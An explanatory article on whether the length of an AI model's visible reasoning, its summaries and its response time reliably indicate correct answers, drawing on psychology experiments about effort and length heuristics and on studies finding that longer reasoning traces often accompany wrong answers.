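# Reasoning length as a misleading sign of reliability for people who oversee AI

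## What people see when an AI reasons, and how a cue can mislead

A reasoning model is an AI system that writes out its working before it gives its answer. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce text one token at a time (a token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word). Earlier models began their answers immediately, but since 2024 developers have trained most leading models to reason first, often at length. Users may see the reasoning itself, a shortened version of it, or only a timer or a pause.

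Longer reasoning, or a longer wait, is a sign that an AI's answer is reliable only if it tends to accompany correct answers. People may treat it as a good sign even when it doesn't, as they might with a colleague who spent the afternoon on a problem instead of replying at once. This can mislead overseers, meaning anyone who must decide whether to accept an AI's output, from an ordinary user to a professional reviewer.

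### Between the question and the answer

A language model computes each new token from all the text before it, including the user's question and what the model has written so far. Once the model has written an intermediate result, it can use that result to compute every later token, including those in the answer. Researchers first made use of this by adding step-by-step solutions to the prompt as examples, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. *ReTrace* (2025), a paper on ways to visualise model reasoning, says that developers now train models to work this way without being prompted to, so that each answer comes with a reasoning trace as a "computational by-product". The reasoning trace is the text that the model writes before its final answer, and trace length is the number of tokens in it.

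Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, says that in a trace the model typically restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops the paths that fail. In one example, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It divides 1071 by 462, which leaves a remainder of 147, then divides 462 by 147, which leaves 21, and then finds that 21 goes into 147 exactly. This working takes a few lines, and the reply begins after it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tells developers to expect anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. A trace of 20,000 tokens is about 15,000 words long, and the answer that follows may be a single line.

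Part of that range comes from the effort setting, which lets a user or developer tell the model how much to reason. OpenAI's levels run from none to max, though not every model supports all of them. Anthropic says that Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks at low, and always reasons at max, with no constraint on depth. None of these levels fixes the length of the reasoning, and at any given level OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones. A model may also run at a different level from the one requested. According to *Thinking Mode*, a guide from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, anyone who asked its V4 Pro model for low effort got high effort until a change scheduled for August 2026.

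AI companies differ in how much of the trace they let people see. DeepSeek returns all of it, in a separate field next to the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic withhold the raw trace and offer a reasoning summary, which is a shortened rewrite. Anthropic's recent models send no reasoning text by default, and whoever builds the application decides whether users see a spinner, a running timer, or nothing while they wait. *ReTrace* notes that raw traces are rarely readable at scale, so even with a full trace, an overseer who scrolls past 15,000 words may learn little more than that the reasoning was long.

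### Trace length, explanation length and response time

People use "length" loosely for all three of these, and the three can move independently.

An explanation is text that a model writes to justify an answer after the choice of answer has already happened. On the page it may look just like a trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, prepared both kinds of text for the same exam problems. DeepSeek's R1 model solved each problem and left a trace. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini condensed the trace into a summary. Then a different DeepSeek model, V3, wrote an explanation that argued for R1's answer. V3 had no part in producing that answer, so its explanation could have run to any length without one extra token of reasoning behind the result. (Some researchers, as Palod and colleagues point out, warn against reading even the trace as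 a faithful record of the computation.)

Summaries make the length of the visible reasoning an even weaker sign of how much reasoning the model did. Anthropic has a separate model write them, and warns customers that the number of tokens they are billed for will not match the number they can see. A few sentences may summarize a very long trace. A long summary also doesn't mean that there was much to think about. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model is asked for the capital of France and answers in six words, but the summary of its reasoning is more than seventy words long.

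Response time is how long the user waits, and one has to say until what. The firm Artificial Analysis measures the speed of commercial AI services, and Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* distinguishes several waits. Time to first token ends when anything at all arrives, which may be the first token of the trace. Time to first answer token includes all the reasoning that precedes the answer, and end-to-end time runs to the last token. For a model that finishes its trace before it starts the answer, roughly:

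$$\text{wait until the answer begins} \approx \text{start-up delay} + \frac{\text{trace length}}{\text{tokens per second}}$$

The speed at which a model produces tokens depends largely on the hardware and software that run it. A trace of 5,000 tokens takes five seconds at 1,000 tokens per second and a minute and forty seconds at 50. Differences of this order exist between commercial providers. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares 15 companies that run the same open OpenAI model at the same effort setting. The firm divides the number of tokens a benchmark task takes by each company's speed, which gives 0.9 minutes per task for Cerebras and 11.2 for Amazon Bedrock. Customers can also pay for a shorter wait. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second from the same model, at a higher price and with no change in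 capability.

Hiding the trace also shortens the wait. If a developer asks Anthropic to omit the reasoning text, the answer starts to appear sooner because the server doesn't have to transmit that text, though the model still writes all of it and the customer still pays for it. Some waits have little to do with reasoning. A busy server causes delay, and so can a long document in the prompt, which is why Epoch AI, a research institute, has measured how the time to first token changes with the length of the input. OpenAI advises developers who want a quick first word to have the model write a short preamble before it reasons in depth. The user then sees the first word early but gets the answer late, so a study that recorded only one of those times would misdescribe the wait.

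### Brunswik's lens model

Showing that reasoning length misleads people requires comparing what it predicts with what they think it predicts. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed a framework for such comparisons, starting from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who wants to know something they cannot observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather, which is called the criterion. The person judges the criterion from cues, such as today's temperature, each of which is an imperfect indicator. The cues are the lens through which the person views the criterion.

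One side of the lens is cue validity, which is how well a cue predicts the criterion. Brunswik called this ecological validity. The other side is cue use, which is how much weight people give the cue when they judge. Kaufmann and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 1955 study by Kenneth Hammond, in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond also had the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. An inkblot feature's validity is measured by its correlation with the test scores, and a clinician's use of it by its correlation with that clinician's estimates, so the two can differ.

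When a person oversees an AI, the criterion is whether the answer is correct, and the judgment is how confident the overseer is in it or whether they accept it. Reasoning length is one cue, along with tone, layout and what the overseer knows about the subject.

Hammond and his colleagues later called the region between cue and criterion a "zone of ambiguity", in part because several causes can produce the same effect, as they can with trace length. A trace may run long because the question is hard, because someone turned up the effort setting, or because the model kept going after further reasoning had stopped helping, which researchers call overthinking. These causes bear differently on correctness, so there is no reason to expect trace length to have the same validity everywhere. Its validity will depend on the model and on which answers one compares. Across many different questions, length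 may mostly reflect difficulty. Comparing several answers by one model to the same question holds difficulty fixed, and there the validity could be smaller, larger or of the opposite sign. Trace length also correlates with other cues. A long trace tends to bring a long wait, so a user who seems to respond to one may be responding to the other, and only an experimenter who varies them separately can tell.

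A cue is misleading when people's use of it does not match its validity. For reasoning length, validity is the correlation *v* between length and correctness, and use is the correlation *u* between length and people's confidence. People may read the cue with the wrong sign, trusting longer reasoning more when the longer traces they see are more often wrong (positive *u*, negative *v*). They may also give weight to length when correct and incorrect answers do not differ in it, so it carries no information (positive *u*, zero *v*). Relying heavily on a weak but genuine cue is close to this second case. Ignoring a good cue wastes information, but it does not count as being misled in this sense.

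Brunswik's diagram also has a feedback arrow, which leads from the judgment back to the person. A weather forecaster, for example, finds out the next day whether it rained. But many people consult an AI because they cannot work out the answer themselves, and they may never learn whether the AI's answer was right. If they misjudge its reliability from the length of the reasoning, they could keep making that mistake for a long time.

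### Calibration and discrimination

A reader's confidence may be too high overall, and it may fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. These faults need separate measures. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) applies both measures to "human confidence", meaning a reader's estimate of the probability that the model's answer is correct, based only on the language the model produced.

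Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. If a reader is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the answers to which that reader gives 0.7 turn out to be right. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts all *N* answers by confidence into *M* bins of equal width, for instance 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. For each bin *B* one takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and then averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

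$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect. Because the formula uses absolute gaps, the total does not reveal whether the reader was over- or underconfident.

Discrimination is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With *C* for confidence, *i* running over the correct answers and *j* over the wrong ones:

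$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{N_{\text{correct}}\,N_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Bigl[I(C_i>C_j)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(C_i=C_j)\Bigr]$$

The indicator *I* is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Steyvers and colleagues print the formula without the term for ties. By common convention, a tie counts as half a success, so a reader who cannot tell the answers apart scores 0.5, the level of chance. A reader who tells them apart perfectly scores 1.

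In an invented example, a model answers ten questions and gets six right. A reader who cannot check the answers sees each one with a short explanation and gives all ten a confidence of 0.6. All ten fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the calibration error is 0. When the same answers come with long explanations, the reader gives all ten 0.8. Accuracy is still 0.6, so the calibration error rises to |0.8 − 0.6| = 0.2. The AUC compares each of the six correct answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. Every pair is tied in both conditions, and a tie counts as half, so the AUC stays at 12/24 = 0.5. The long explanations make the reader more confident but no better at telling which four answers are wrong.

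Explanation length has no validity in this case, since 60 percent of the answers are correct at either length, yet the reader uses it, to the extent of 0.2. This makes it a misleading cue of the no-information kind. Suppose the reader accepts any answer that seems at least 70 percent likely to be right. They would accept none of the ten answers if the explanations were short and all ten if they were long. Four of those ten are wrong, and accepting an AI's wrong answer is overreliance. But the reader would also accept six right answers that they would have rejected with short explanations, so whether they end up better or worse off depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

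Good calibration doesn't guarantee usefulness, either. Suppose a second reader gives 0.8 to the six correct answers and 0.3 to the four wrong ones. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24, worse than both figures above, but the AUC is 1, so this reader could pick out every error. The first reader had a calibration error of 0 but could pick out none.

### Which studies measure validity and which measure use

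Researchers can compute the AUC for a cue as well as for a reader. With trace length in place of confidence, the AUC is the probability that a random correct answer has a longer trace than a random wrong one. A value below 0.5 means that longer traces tend to go with errors. A researcher can measure a cue's validity this way without human subjects, by collecting a model's outputs, counting the tokens in the traces and marking the answers against a key. Experiments that turn a model's reasoning up or down also study the link between reasoning and correctness, but they test whether more reasoning causes the model to be right more often. Even if more reasoning helped on every question, long traces could still predict errors if the model wrote most on the questions it was most likely to fail.

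Measuring how people use length as a cue requires observing their judgments or behavior. Experimenters show readers the same answer with more or less text, or after a shorter or longer delay, and record their confidence or whether they accept it. Psychologists ran such experiments on human work and messages well before chatbots. Votes and usage logs from public chatbots also provide evidence from outside the laboratory, but there the longer reply may also be better, so preferring it need not be a mistake. A study that covers only one side of the lens, either how length relates to reliability or how people use length, cannot establish that length misleads. It needs a matching study of the other side, with the same kind of length and, as nearly as possible, the same kind of model and question.

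## Psychology experiments on effort, message length and waiting before AI chatbots

Psychologists measured how people use effort, length and delay as cues long before reasoning models existed. In most of their experiments, researchers randomly choose who is told that something took longer or who gets the longer text. The cue therefore doesn't predict quality within the experiment, though in ordinary life better work often does take longer.

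### Effort as a sign of quality

The effort heuristic is the habit of judging how good something is by how much work went into it. The best-known evidence is a set of three experiments that Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt published in 2004. According to the encyclopedia entry *Effort heuristic*, their participants judged a poem, paintings, and medieval arms and armor, and the researchers varied how much effort the maker had supposedly spent. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) describes the experiment with paintings, in which participants evaluated two works by the same artist. Some heard that she had finished the first in 18 hours and the second in 4, and others heard the reverse. Participants gave a better rating to whichever painting had supposedly taken longer. Each painting was described both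 ways, so a difference in merit between them can't explain the result.

A timer next to a chatbot's answer gives the user much the same information as the 18 hours. But people don't always infer quality from effort. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) gave participants one of two ideas before they judged a work: that good art takes effort, or that good art takes talent. A subtler version changed only whether participants rated talent or quality first. Whether effort counted in a work's favor depended on which idea they had in mind. People seem to infer quality from effort because of a theory they hold about the task, and they can switch to a different theory.

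Slowness can also suggest doubt. Efendić and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro about two people who each found a wallet full of cash and kept it. Participants thought the one who hesitated was less dishonest, because the delay suggested inner conflict. Efendić and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Kupor and colleagues, in which people rated a decision more highly if more thought had gone into it, but only if the decision was hard. Extra thought tended to lower the ratings of easy decisions, though not always by a statistically significant amount. By that logic, people could think less of a model that spends two minutes reasoning about a question that looks trivial.

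### Long messages and readers who know little

Research on persuasion bears on how people respond to long texts, including reasoning traces. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished two ways of reading a persuasive message. Systematic readers weigh the arguments, while heuristic readers save effort by applying a simple rule, such as that experts are usually right. In a later chapter, Chaiken included a message's length and its number of arguments among the features on which readers can base such rules.

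Chaiken's own 1980 data don't show that length matters most to readers with little at stake, as it should if people use length as a shortcut when they have little reason to read closely. Undergraduates read an interview in which a university administrator gave either two or six arguments for a proposal, such as switching to trimesters. Some had a stake in the proposal because they expected to discuss it at a later session. Among these involved readers, six arguments shifted opinion by about 3.0 points on a 15-point scale, and two arguments by about 1.3. Among the uninvolved readers, the shifts were about 2.3 and 1.5, a difference small enough to be chance. The uninvolved readers responded instead to whether the administrator was likable. However, the test of whether the number of arguments affected the two groups differently fell well short of significance (p = 0.24). Six arguments also contain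 more substance than two, so the involved readers may have been responding to the substance rather than the length.

A 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo better fits the idea of a shortcut. According to a Japanese summary, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number"), students read a case for introducing a graduation exam either the next year or in ten years. When the exam was ten years off, the number of arguments affected their opinions but the quality did not. When it was a year off, quality did matter, and extra arguments made the message more persuasive if they were strong and less persuasive if they were weak. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, a later experiment, had less clear results. It compared three arguments with nine, and gave some students a real stake by letting them vote on their own final exam questions.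 The arguments were of moderate quality, and neither their number nor the stake had a significant main effect.

None of this isolates length, because a message with more arguments also has more content. *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) came closer. Wood and colleagues wrote each of three arguments against environmental preservation in a long version of about 160 words and a short version of about 77. The long versions were wordier and more detailed but made essentially the same points, and people in a pretest rated the long and short versions as similar in strength. A week or two before reading the arguments, 120 psychology students listed the facts they could recall about preservation and anything they had done about it. Wood and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by the length of these lists,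 which they used as a measure of how much each student had to draw on.

Before reading, the students averaged 2.2 on a 15-point scale on which higher numbers mean less support for preservation. Afterwards, the least informed students, who had listed least, averaged about 5.4 if they had read the long arguments and 3.9 if they had read the short ones. The better informed, who had listed most, averaged about 3.5 and 3.4. Strong arguments moved the better-informed students more than weak ones did. This was not true of the least informed, who were, if anything, moved more by the weak arguments.

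The evidence that length swayed uninformed students is stronger than the evidence that knowledge protects people from it. With about 40 students in each group, the overall test for a difference between the groups was not significant (p < 0.17). Students rated the long arguments as no more valid than the short ones, but they rated the speaker of the long ones as slightly more expert (p = 0.05). This suggests that length might raise people's trust in a source, such as an AI, without changing their opinion of what it wrote.

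Overseers need knowledge as well as involvement to check an answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own lease may care a great deal about the answer, but if they know no property law, they have nothing to check it against, much like Wood and colleagues' least informed readers. A professional reviewer has both the motive and the knowledge to check, at least within their own specialty. The comparison with AI is loose, though, because these students were forming opinions on a question with no right answer, and the longest message they read was about 480 words.

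### The labor illusion: the display and the wait

Many users never read a trace. They wait while the screen shows them something. Buell and Norton (2011) studied this situation with mock websites in *The Labor Illusion*. They found that the appearance of work on the customer's behalf, which they call the "labor illusion," could make people value a service more even when the results were identical.

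In the first experiment, 266 people searched a travel website for the same trip. Some got the results instantly and the rest waited between 10 and 60 seconds. Everyone who waited saw a progress bar, and some also saw a running display of the sites supposedly being searched and the fares "found" so far. All participants received the same list of flights, then answered four questions rating the service, including its quality and what they would pay for it. The average rating on a 7-point scale was 5.36 with the display and 4.96 without it. Ratings generally fell as the wait grew longer, but the display's advantage was about the same at every duration.

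In the second experiment, 118 people each used an instant website and a slow one that returned the same flights, then said which they preferred. When the slow site displayed its work, 62 percent preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63 percent after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, 42 percent preferred it after 30 seconds and 23 percent after a minute.

A third experiment, with 143 people, makes it possible to put rough sizes on the two effects. Some participants saw, before the search, a list of about 100 sites that the service was going to check. The average ratings of value were:

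| What the site showed | Instant results | 30-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the search | 4.76 | 3.82 |
| A list of sites beforehand | 4.97 | 4.49 |
| A running display of the search | not possible | 5.13 |

Waiting without any information lowered the rating by 0.94 points. The running display raised it by 1.31 points, more than offsetting the loss. Showing work takes time, so nobody could see the display without waiting, and its effect on its own remains unknown.

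The effect does not seem to come from a belief that the site had done more. People who saw the list and then waited thought the service had searched 53 sites on average, while those who watched the running display thought it had searched 28, yet the group that waited valued the service less. In Buell and Norton's statistical model, the display increases the sense of effort, which increases gratitude, which in turn increases value. Their fourth experiment varied the amount of work by having the site search either 3 or 36 sources. The number of sources had no significant effect on ratings, but the display raised them significantly, from 4.46 to 4.89. When they looked at each version separately, that gain was clear only in the 36-source version.

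A scrolling trace or a stream of short summaries is a display of this kind. However, Buell and Norton measured how much people valued the service overall, and gratitude towards a service isn't the same as confidence that its answer is correct. They do report similar results for the question about quality alone.

Their last experiment found a limit. Visitors to a mock dating site received a "perfect match" whose photograph was attractive, average or unattractive. When the photograph was attractive, they rated the service 4.06 after a 15-second wait with the display and 3.34 when it was instant, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. When the photograph was unattractive, the ratings were 2.47 with the same wait and display and 3.24 for instant service. People could see that the service had tried hard and failed, and they marked it down for that. A person who asks an AI whether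 two medicines are safe together often can't see that the answer is poor, so visible effort could still appeal to them when the answer is wrong.

### Why slowness can count against a machine

People judge slow predictions differently when they come from machines. Efendić and colleagues ran seven studies with 1,928 people in total. In a typical one, participants imagined that they were sales officers who had to consult either a colleague or an algorithm. For each product, they learned how quickly the prediction had come, such as "immediately" or "after a long pause", and rated how accurate they thought it was. They rated slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones if a human had made them, but as less accurate if an algorithm had.

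Their explanation is that people take slowness as a sign of effort in both humans and machines, but interpret that effort according to how hard they think the task is. They see effort on a hard task as a sign of care, but effort on an easy task as a bad sign, since the work should not have needed it. How hard they think prediction is depends on who is doing it. In Study 3, 81 percent said that predicting sales was difficult for a human, while 79 percent said it was easy for an algorithm.

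The same study tested 486 people to see whether slowness affects perceived accuracy by changing perceived effort. On a 7-point scale, they rated the accuracy of slow human predictions at 4.85 and fast ones at 3.34. The difference was much smaller and reversed for the algorithm, whose slow predictions scored 4.69 and fast ones 4.91. Slowness raised perceived effort for both. Greater perceived effort went with higher perceived accuracy for humans, but the two were unrelated for algorithms. This explains why slowness doesn't make algorithms seem more accurate, but not why it makes them seem less accurate. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may see slowness in a machine as a sign of "bugginess".

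Two versions of Study 4, with 100 people each, tested whether beliefs about difficulty drive the effect by changing those beliefs. The instructions described some predictions as very difficult, because only one or two useful pieces of information were available, and others as easy, because there were nine or ten. On difficult predictions, people rated slow answers as more accurate, with no sign that this depended on whether a human or an algorithm had made them. On easy predictions, they rated slow answers as less accurate, though this was significant in only one version. Difficulty did not explain the whole effect, since people still judged slowness more favorably in humans than in algorithms. But it is the part most relevant to reasoning models, because people often consult them on questions that look hard.

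The remaining studies tested how the penalty develops and whether people act on it. Study 5 used real forecasts of English football matches. The gap between fast and slow grew from 0.44 points on the first forecast to 0.78 on the twelfth, so experience with a slow algorithm made people harsher. Study 6 added a group who learned nothing about response time. They were about as likely to turn to a human colleague as people who saw fast predictions, which suggests that the difference comes from slowness reducing trust rather than speed increasing it. In Study 7, 200 people chose three forecasts each and earned a bonus for each correct one. The stated response times, about 1 to 3 seconds for fast forecasts and 11 to 13 for slow ones, were assigned at random, yet people chose fast forecasts 63.5 percent of the time. Americans, who knew less about the league, favored fast forecasts more strongly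 than Britons did (67.6 percent against 59.3), much as Wood and colleagues' least informed readers relied more on length.

In a supplementary study by the same team that varied expertise, however, people rated slow predictions as more accurate from both humans and algorithms when the source had only average expertise. The machine penalty is small and seems to depend on the setting. It also comes from judgments of a statistical tool that produced a number or named a winner, and today's users may think differently about a chatbot that writes paragraphs of reasoning.

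### Delay as time to think

Efendić and colleagues' participants mostly read about delays. People who sit through a delay may use the time to think about the problem. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) argue that speed may be the wrong goal when software helps with a serious decision, such as whether to consider a prisoner for parole. They found that a slower response can help people judge more accurately how good the algorithm is.

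If people treat a delay only as a cue, as in the effort heuristic, it should raise or lower their trust in good and bad advice alike. If they instead use the time to form their own view, the delay should help them tell good advice from bad.

In *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion*, Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023) ran a laboratory experiment in which 116 students took advice from an AI and had a financial incentive to do well. The researchers varied whether the AI responded quickly or slowly, and whether the task called for quick intuitive judgment or slow deliberation. On both kinds of task, students showed less algorithm aversion (reluctance to use a machine's advice) when the AI responded slowly. Efendić and colleagues found the opposite for algorithms. The students may have credited the slow AI with more effort, or they may have used the pause to think and become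 more willing to listen. Greater willingness to take advice is an improvement only if the advice is good.

### Predictions for a model that visibly reasons

Suppose a chatbot shows "Thought for 90 seconds" above its answer, with no reasoning text. The effort heuristic predicts that users will trust the answer more than one that came at once. Efendić and colleagues' account predicts that the delay will raise trust if the question looks hard, and lower it if the question looks like something a computer ought to answer instantly. Buell and Norton's results suggest that in either case, users who had nothing to watch during the wait will value the service less. Later experiments with chatbots vary such delays directly.

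If the reasoning scrolls past during the same 90 seconds, the labor illusion implies that users will value the service more than after a silent wait, and perhaps more than an instant reply. Wood and colleagues' results imply that a longer text will persuade users who know little about the subject, even if the extra words add nothing. An expert with a stake in the answer might instead be less persuaded, since a long trace gives them more weak steps to find. Petty and Cacioppo's involved readers counted weak arguments against the message.

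The results conflict most sharply on whether people trust a machine more when it seems to put in more effort. Users' beliefs about difficulty could explain part of this conflict. A long visible trace, full of false starts and corrections, may convince users that the question is hard for the model, in which case Efendić and colleagues' account would predict more trust. None of these experiments tested that idea. If it is right, length would sway people most on questions that look difficult, where they are also least able to check the answer.

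The other conflict is over whether a delay acts as a cue or gives people time to think. Measuring average trust can't settle this, because trust could rise in either case. An experimenter has to include wrong answers and record which ones people accept. Neither the mock travel and dating sites nor the essays on preservation included wrong answers.

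## Records of model outputs: are longer traces more often wrong?

In most records of model outputs that researchers have marked against known answers, wrong answers have longer traces than right ones, so the validity *v* of trace length is negative. The size of the effect varies widely, and some of the effect comes from the questions rather than the reasoning.

### Question difficulty

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It writes mostly short traces for the easy questions and mostly long ones for the hard. Within each group, short and long traces are right equally often:

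| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 72 of 80 correct (90%) | 18 of 20 correct (90%) |
| Hard questions | 8 of 20 correct (40%) | 32 of 80 correct (40%) |
| All questions | 80 of 100 correct (80%) | 50 of 100 correct (50%) |

In the bottom row, long traces look much less reliable than short ones, although length is unrelated to accuracy within either group. Difficulty is a confound because it affects both the length of the trace and the chance of a correct answer.

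In this example, an overseer who can't tell the easy questions from the hard ones should trust short traces more, because a short trace suggests that the question was easy. The overseer learns nothing more from the length if they already know that the question is hard. In either case, they shouldn't conclude that the extra reasoning did any harm.

In multiplication, difficulty can almost entirely determine whether a model answers correctly. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 model always succeeded at multiplying numbers of up to six digits, however long its trace, and almost always failed with numbers of more than twelve digits. If R1 also writes longer traces for the larger numbers, pooling the two groups would make length look like a strong predictor of error.

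One remedy is to sort questions by difficulty first, but this works only if the sorting doesn't depend on the answers being studied. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026), a paper on models that reason about images, calls a question easy if both its own model and a comparison model get it right, and hard if both get it wrong. Its model wrote the shortest traces on easy questions and the longest on hard ones. But all its answers to easy questions are right by definition, and all its answers to hard ones are wrong, so the result shows only that wrong answers have longer traces.

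### Several answers to the same question

Comparing traces for the same question removes the confound. A model picks each token partly at random, so its traces for the same question vary in length.

Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, took 150 problems from five mathematics collections and had two small models answer each problem ten times. DeepSeek had made both models by distillation, training them on the outputs of a larger model, R1. Yi and colleagues dropped the problems on which all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong, since those leave nothing to compare. On the rest, wrong answers were on average 5,541 tokens longer than right answers to the same problem for one model and 5,910 tokens longer for the other, a difference of more than 4,000 words in each case.

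Part of this gap may come from traces that never finished. Yi and colleagues set a limit of 16,000 tokens for their evaluations. A model that reaches the limit stops in the middle of its reasoning, usually without an answer. The grader therefore marks the longest traces wrong, including any that would have reached the right answer at 20,000 tokens. The limit probably mattered here, because the larger model's outputs averaged 11,382 tokens on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. But a higher limit would not have led every trace to a right answer. Yi and colleagues reproduce one that had broken down into the word "Wait", repeated among stray words and punctuation.

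If an output is cut off before it gives an answer, overseers have no wrong answer to accept. Counting cut-off outputs as errors therefore makes length look like a better warning sign than it is for the answers people receive. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, advises researchers to report the token limit and the share of cut-off outputs separately for each benchmark, because a pooled figure can hide the benchmarks where the limit matters.

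A few very long traces can also inflate an average. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to reason about mathematics and then tested it on trivia questions. The mean trace was about three and a half times as long for wrong answers as for right ones (2,846 characters against 795), but the median was only about a third longer (836 against 631).

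*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest within-question study. It covers ten models, including R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The questions were 300 American mathematics competition problems from the HARP collection and the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test written by experts. Each model answered every question 16 times.

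To hold difficulty fixed, Feng and colleagues measured each trace against the average for its own question. Write $L_{qi}$ for the length of the *i*-th trace on question *q*, and $C_{qi}$ for its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A bar marks the average over the traces for that question. The within-question correlation is then

$$r=\mathrm{corr}\bigl(L_{qi}-\bar L_q,\;\;C_{qi}-\bar C_q\bigr)$$

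If a model's traces average 10,000 characters on one question and 50,000 on another, a 12,000-character trace on the first and a 52,000-character trace on the second both count as 2,000 characters longer than usual.

This correlation was negative for most of the models, on both mathematics and science. It was most consistent on the harder mathematics problems. Results on the easier ones were mixed, and for some of the DeepSeek models longer traces occasionally went with more correct answers. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model can solve an easy question in many ways, so its choice of approach matters less. Claude 3.7 showed no significant correlation on the science questions as a whole, but it showed one on those rated "hard graduate".

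Traces for the same question can still differ in other ways that affect accuracy. For most of the models, Feng and colleagues mixed traces from four settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. If a higher temperature makes traces both longer and less accurate, it would produce some of the correlation by itself. Both this study and *ShorterBetter* also leave out questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. Such questions may make up much of what people ask, and length can't help tell right answers from wrong ones when a model's answers to a question are all right or all wrong.

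Still, the within-question results rule out difficulty as the whole explanation. People often ask a chatbot the same question twice and, if the answers differ, keep the one with more reasoning behind it. On hard questions, and with most of these models, they will tend to keep the worse answer.

### Failed branches

A trace can be long because the solution has many steps or because the model went down several dead ends. Feng and colleagues separated the two by having Claude 3.7 turn each trace into a diagram, with one node for each step and with abandoned attempts marked as failed. They then computed the failed-step fraction:

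$$\text{failed-step fraction}=\frac{\text{number of failed steps}}{\text{number of all steps}}$$

A 20-step trace in which the model abandoned two steps has a failed-step fraction of 0.1, while a ten-step trace in which it abandoned five has a fraction of 0.5. Someone going by the failed-step fraction would prefer the longer trace, even though it would look worse to someone going by length.

The failed-step fraction predicted correctness better than length did, probably because length includes both useful steps and dead ends. Its within-question correlation with accuracy was negative and significant for all ten models on both sets of questions. Feng and colleagues also measured the number of steps on the most direct path from problem to answer. In mathematics, traces with a longer direct path were more often right for nearly all the models, which suggests that having more real steps does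 not make a solution more likely to be wrong.

A "failed" step is one the model abandoned, whether or not the step was incorrect. A trace can reach a wrong answer without any failed steps, so a low fraction of failed steps doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

Feng and colleagues also used these measures to choose between answers. Each model wrote 64 answers to every question in GPQA-Diamond and in the 2025 edition of AIME, and the researchers kept the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. On AIME this improved accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percent over a random choice. Choosing the answer with the shortest trace also helped most models, though not gpt-oss-120b. These results show that the measures predict correctness, which is what an overseer needs. Feng and colleagues also treat them as causal evidence, but choosing among finished answers does not change how the model produced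 them.

Choosing the shortest trace can lower accuracy. On a set of HARP problems, choosing the shortest of 64 traces reduced the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen models to zero. Feng and colleagues suspect that these models had seen the problems in training, which might make their shortest traces unusual.

A further experiment changed the traces themselves. The researchers took 80 wrong traces from R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b and cut each one off just after a failed branch. They let the model continue from there eight times, then did the same with the branch removed or replaced by a short summary. The share of continuations that reached the right answer was:

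| Where the trace was cut | Branch kept | Summary only | Branch removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Removing the branch added 8 to 14 percentage points. Feng and colleagues conclude that a dead end biases what follows even after the model has abandoned it. That fits how these models work, since the abandoned text stays in the context and the model computes every later token partly from it.

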